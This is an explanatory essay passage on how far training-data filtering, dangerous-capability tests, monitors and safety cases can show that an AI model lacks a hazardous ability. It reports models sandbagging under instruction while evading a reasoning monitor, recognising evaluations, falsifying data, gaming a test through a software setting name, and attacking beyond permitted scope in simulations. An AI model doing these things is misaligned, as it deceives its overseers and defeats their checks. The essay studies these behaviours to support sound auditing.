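O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list technical terms from the 24,453 papers. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. It removed 9.36 percent of documents in a shorter final phase of training and a slightly smaller share in the main phase. A gentler version passed the flagged documents to a second model, which restored the harmless ones. Even with this step, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

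When each answer was rated separately, the strictly filtered model scored 24.4 percent, about chance level, compared with 36.3 percent for the unfiltered model. On the multiple-choice version, filtering reduced accuracy only from 43.0 to 35.4 percent. By the earlier formula for guessing, a model that scores 35.4 percent knows about 14 percent of the answers, and one at 24.4 percent knows none. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions. They also found that training filtered models on deliberately false biology often raised their scores, though it cannot have taught them many correct facts.

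Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed tokens instead of whole documents from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It could still produce medical words but usually misused them, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

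These are large reductions in knowledge, but even an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power has some. The filter also makes mistakes. Its token classifier scored 0.894 on a standard measure of accuracy, so it misses about one medical token in ten if its two kinds of error are equally common. So a record proving that a developer ran this filter does not prove that the remaining text contained no medicine.

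More recent work has measured how much further training it takes to undo the ignorance. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters. After further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, the model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered one. They then added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many.

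Slower relearning does not necessarily mean greater ignorance. A filtered model has not seen the text, whereas a suppressed model has seen some of it and learned to predict it badly. An evaluator who measures knowledge by relearning speed could therefore overestimate a suppressed model's ignorance.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that read protein sequences instead of text. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins but almost no worse at predicting other proteins. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

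| Study | Largest model | What the researchers removed | What it took to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Documents with terms from hazardous biology | The filter resisted up to 305 million tokens of training on hazardous biology |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical tokens | About 13 times as many tokens as for a model that had unlearned medicine |
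| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical documents | 0.10 million tokens, or 2.09 million with suppression |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |

The numbers of tokens are not directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions about specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which may improve as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary and style. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even a training run on 305 million tokens would cost only about $50. Getting the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the hazardous-biology papers came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material might be harder still to collect.

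### Facts that nobody supplied

A model can also infer facts that are not stated in its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the distances between various known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". No training example identified the city, but a model could state that it was Paris and answer questions about it. Three distances are usually enough to fix a point on a map, so a filter that removed every document naming Paris would still have left enough information to infer the answer. Treutlein and colleagues found such inferences unreliable, especially in smaller models.

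Small leaks can have a similar effect. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents.

The protein experiments show how much a model can learn about an omitted subject from related ones. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their models ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins, scoring them with a correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking. Increasing the unfiltered model from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised its score by 0.196. The same increase raised the score of a model trained without proteins labelled as viral by 0.071, about 36 percent as much, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 60 percent. Some of this smaller gain may come from non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which this version of the filter left in.

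Filtering out viral proteins hardly changed the score for the virus family that includes influenza. The largest model's correlation fell by an average of 0.018 over nine tests. Either the model learned from the remaining proteins nearly everything it would have learned from the viral ones, or the unfiltered model had learned little about influenza. An auditor who knew only that the developer had removed every influenza protein could not tell how much the model knew about influenza.

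Larger models make this harder to judge. Maiwald and colleagues and Rathi and Radford both found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow. Filtering works better at scale by that measure, but the filtered protein models also improved with size. A claim that a small model can't work something out from its training data may therefore be false for a larger model trained on the same data.

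O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data suits precise facts, which appear in few documents, better than general tendencies such as producing toxic text. This suggests that ignorance of precise facts may also be easier to certify. The exact sequence of a newly made virus is close to a random string, so a model that has never seen it is unlikely to guess it. A general method for growing viruses is much easier to piece together from ordinary biology.

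The filtered models could still use the missing facts when someone put them in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at doing so, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document may not need the model's help to read it. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by leaving hazardous facts out of the model, storing them in a separate database, and connecting the database only for users it trusts.

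## What can a dangerous-capability audit truthfully claim?

AI companies can seldom prove what a model does not know, but they still have to decide which safeguards each new model needs. Their safety policies tie these decisions to capability thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its "Critical Capability Levels" as levels at which a model may, without mitigations, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI has two main levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help with creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

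A developer that places a model below a threshold is claiming that the model lacks an ability. In May 2025 Anthropic declined to make this claim about Claude Opus 4. It released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft of the weights and measures against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 passed the threshold for these safeguards, but activated them because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3.

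Under this rule, inconclusive evidence leads to more safeguards, so a developer doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before adding them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards, applies a similar rule. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests. The company treated it as High as a precaution, but noted that later laboratory studies might change that classification. The strictness of the rule depends on what evidence the developer requires to rule out a dangerous capability.

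The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a standard for the effort they put into testing. For models that may pose systemic risks, signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes both underperformance and deception by the model, including sandbagging. Their elicitation must match what realistic attackers could manage, which may mean changing the tools and computing budget or fine-tuning the model. The code also calls for safety margins that allow for weak elicitation. A developer could meet these duties and still miss an ability, because state-of-the-art methods don't reveal every ability a model has.

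### What the 2026 system cards report

Safeguards can lower a score even when the model isn't hiding anything. When independent testers sent Claude Fable 5 a prompt that Anthropic's filters flagged, the prompt never reached the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and testers who used Claude Code had to search its logs to find out which model had replied. Testers who used the API got a refusal, which they could score as a failure or retry on Opus 4.8, but neither choice measures what Fable 5 knows.

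OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3 percent without this adjustment, below the indicative threshold of 80 percent. Counting refusals and partial answers given for safety reasons as correct raised the score to 90 percent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give about 86 percent here. OpenAI calls the 90 percent figure a conservative upper bound on performance. That holds only if the model did not deliberately choose wrong answers to hide its knowledge, because those answers would still be marked wrong.

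For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI used four prediction tests and ran a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse.

| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.528 | Not listed | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
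| Which mutations appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra crossed none of these thresholds, and the gaps look comfortable. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. However, the company calls its thresholds preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. The tests are also indirect. For example, the cell-entry test covers only existing viral proteins, while the threshold concerns the design of new threats.

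The helpful-only version did worse than Astra on the human protein, so removing refusals does not guarantee a model's best performance. On an older protein-binding test, both versions scored 0 percent, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent. OpenAI is retiring that test, partly because some earlier versions of Astra had worked out how many candidates were correct from the name of a setting in the test software.

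The capability tests used various prompts and, where relevant, supporting software. OpenAI describes the results as a lower bound and says that further fine-tuning and longer runs, among other things, might reveal more capability. Raising the computing budget alone may not be enough to reveal a model's best performance. Anthropic noted in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort and not at the maximum setting.

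#### Checks for sandbagging

Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 includes a section on sandbagging and situational awareness. In a September 2026 card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging". How reassuring this is depends on how often the monitoring would detect sandbagging when it occurs.

OpenAI measured how well its own monitors detect sandbagging by instructing models to sandbag. On questions from WMDP, the set that includes the biology test discussed earlier, the instruction lowered accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A second model read the written reasoning and looked for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

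A monitor that catches one sandbagged answer in ten might still expose a model that sandbags on hundreds of questions, if the monitor rarely raises false alarms. But the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also sees the answers, caught almost none of the sandbagging on WMDP. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

These experiments measure what Astra can do when instructed, and they do not show that it sandbags without being told to. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and mentioned the monitor, but didn't ask it to evade detection, the monitor detected sandbagging on WMDP about as well as when Astra didn't know about the monitor.

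Monitors also have less reasoning to read. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, has a 50% chance of solving a math problem that takes a person 30.9 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

#### Recognizing a test

Models' reasoning now often includes remarks that they may be in a test. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol more than 54,000 tasks taken from its employees' past use of its coding agent. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6 percent of runs and Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. In tests of deception and sabotage by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra's rate was 41.1 percent at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum.

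These rates include only what a model writes down. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though it has so far found only modest effects on behavior. As argued earlier, a model that can tell test inputs from deployment inputs can hold back only in tests, whether or not it does.

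Developers have sometimes discounted their own results for this reason. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from three families of extreme scenarios, such as one designed to tempt a model into blackmail. Anthropic said it did not trust the model's behavior in these scenarios to be representative, because the model had often remarked that they looked like tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

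Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also addresses the problem in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" and sections on outside testing. The report's assessment of loss of control lists key assumptions separately, so readers can see which conditions the conclusion depends on.

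#### What outside testers could do

The table compares four of the outside organizations that tested Astra, which worked under quite different conditions.

| Tester | Subject | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, two of them with fast access and visible reasoning | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
| UK AI Security Institute | Alignment and ease of monitoring | Limited time, and no completed agent tests of monitoring | Attacks outside the permitted scope in some simulations |
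| SecureBio | Biology | A helpful-only version, and capability tests with production filters off | Highest scores yet on two virology tests |
| Irregular | Hacking | Isolated test environments without internet access | 86 of 226 challenges solved on one suite |

Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it measured were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often recognized the tests and the testing period was short. SecureBio had access to a helpful-only version, which let it rule out refusals, a common explanation of a low score. An auditor with access only to the public product could not have ruled them out.

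The hacking results show how much a failure to find a capability can depend on how testers look for it. In Irregular's tests, Astra never successfully attacked a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents, web access and many hours of running time. Without technical guidance, it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working exploit in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some protections, and Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke into a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. The two groups used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened", so their results don't contradict each other. But someone who read only Irregular's results could have placed Astra below the Critical threshold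 in cybersecurity, which OpenAI judged it to have reached.

### From a lower bound to a safety case

As Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024, evaluations give only lower bounds on what a model can do. Mahran concludes that a safety case must assume the model cooperates if it infers an inability from behavior alone. He adds that the evaluator gets no warning when a test is too coarse, because a pass looks the same as a pass on an adequate test.

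More access can replace part of that assumption with evidence. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors with white-box access can run stronger attacks, study a model's internal workings and fine-tune it. Documents, code and training data help them decide what to test. Developers worry that such access could leak their models, and the paper suggests secure interfaces, on-site audits and legal agreements. The auditing game supports the paper's case, though AISI notes that outside testers often lack the access needed for the more promising methods.

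An inability safety case sets out how test results are supposed to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for cases about hacking ability. The developer first identifies ways a model could cause unacceptable harm, such as helping a novice attack a company. For each, it chooses proxy tasks that any model posing that risk would have to be able to do. It then specifies how to run the tests, including which tools and elicitation methods to use, and argues from the results that the model can't do the tasks.

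Each step can fail separately. The list of risks may be incomplete, a model may be dangerous without being able to do the proxy task, or the tests may elicit too little of its ability. Laying out the steps lets a reviewer challenge a specific one, as Barrett and colleagues did with Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

That safety case held that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth. DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth, and reported that the models it tested lacked both abilities. If each set of tests had a 10 percent chance of missing an ability the model had, and the errors were independent, both sets would miss only 1 percent of the time. The errors would not be independent if the model were sandbagging. A model that recognized the tests and hid one ability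 could probably hide the other too, so the chance of both sets missing could be close to 10 percent.

Developers also argue by comparing a new model with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) used the model's continuity with earlier ones as evidence that it lacked the ability to scheme. Such comparisons save work, but they carry over any error in the assessment of the earlier model. They are also valid only if the new model does its best, since one that sandbagged would look no more capable than its predecessor.

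### How much a failed search should count

A developer can make a reasonable decision without proof that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Engineers approve bridges and regulators approve medicines on evidence that leaves some risk, and a rule that demanded certainty about AI models would reject careful and careless audits alike. The developer needs to know how much an audit lowers the probability that the model has the capability, and whether the remaining probability is low enough for the decision at hand.

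Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a model has the ability, and let *d* be the chance that the search would find it if it were there. Assume that the search never reports an ability that is absent. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a failed search is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p* is 20 percent.

| Chance of finding the ability, *d* | Probability of the ability after a failed search |
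|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 22% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 1.2% |

The second row uses the lower limit given earlier for the auditing game's best method, which worked on two models out of two. Success on 60 out of 60 would support the last row.

Suppose that releasing a model with the ability but without extra safeguards would cause an average loss 50 times what the safeguards cost, and that the safeguards would prevent this loss. They are then worthwhile whenever the probability of the ability is above 1/50, or 2 percent. If that probability was 20 percent before the search, a failed search can justify leaving the safeguards out only if *d* is at least 92 percent. An evaluator could support that figure, at 95 percent confidence, by finding the ability in 36 out of 36 suitable control models.

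If the loss were 1,000 units, the probability would have to fall below 0.1 percent and *d* would have to be at least 99.6 percent. Supporting that value of *d* would take about 750 control models without a miss. So for the worst harms, adequate evidence may be nearly as hard to get as proof, and adding the safeguards may cost less than showing they are unnecessary.

The *d* a search needs also depends on the starting probability, *p*. With a loss of 50 units, a *d* of 61 percent is enough if *p* is 5 percent, but *d* has to be 98 percent if *p* is 50 percent. Tests therefore have to improve as models get closer to a threshold, even if the threshold stays the same.

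All of these figures depend on the control models resembling the model under test. If one in ten models with the ability would hide it from every method the auditor has, *d* can't exceed 90 percent, however well those methods work on the controls.

### Wording a claim that an auditor could defend

Suppose a developer asks an outside auditor whether Heron, an invented mid-sized model, can break into a company's network by itself. The auditor finds no successful attack and could report:

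> Between October 5 and November 6, 2026, the auditor tested Heron 1.3 on 60 simulated company networks, drawn at random from a published generator. An attack had nine stages and succeeded if the model took control of the server that manages user accounts, without human help. The auditor had the weights and a version trained not to refuse, but did not see the training data. It tried several sets of prompts and tools, then fine-tuned the model on 100 worked attacks on other networks. It allowed ten attempts per network, each with up to 50 million tokens, and spent 600 hours of staff time. Heron took over none of the networks, and its best attempt completed five stages. At 95 percent confidence, Heron would take over fewer than 5 percent of networks from this generator under these conditions. The auditor had decided in advance to make no claim if any attempt came within three stages of success.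 The same procedure brought out the ability in all 40 control models that had it but hid it. The claim assumes that Heron hides nothing more effectively than those models did, that the simulated networks are no harder to attack than real ones, and that attackers have no better tools or larger budgets than the auditor. The claim expires on May 6, 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the weights, connects new tools or publishes a method that gets a control model two stages further.

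The two statistical statements cover different errors. The 5 percent figure, which comes from 60 networks without a success, is an upper limit on how often Heron would succeed if it performed as well as it could. The results from the 40 control models address the possibility that Heron performed below its ability. They support a *d* of about 93 percent, which would reduce a starting probability of 20 percent to about 1.8 percent. That is just low enough for the developer who could lose 50 units, but far too high for the one who could lose 1,000.

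The margin of three stages allows for attackers who are somewhat better at elicitation than the auditor. Its size is a judgment that the auditor should justify, for instance by reporting how many stages fine-tuning added. If fine-tuning took Heron from two stages to five, another gain of the same size would take it to eight, and the margin would look small.

An audit's claims need an expiry date because tools and models change quickly. In one OpenAI test of whether models could break out of restricted software environments, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 1 of 22 targets and GPT-6 Astra on 10. A claim about Heron 1.3 therefore shouldn't be applied to Heron 1.4 without new tests, even if the developer describes the update as minor.

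The audit would not justify a press release saying that "independent experts have confirmed that Heron cannot carry out cyberattacks". It did not test phishing, writing malware or helping a human hacker, all of which people would count as cyberattacks. The press release would also omit the budget and tools that qualify "cannot", and the assumption behind "confirmed" that Heron hid nothing from the auditor.

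"Testers found no evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities" would be true even if the testers had asked only five questions and the model had refused them all. Astra never attacked the decoy systems planted in one of its tests, but six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised its wording to clarify that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The UK institute's simulations, which were harder and involved a different temptation, had produced attacks outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.
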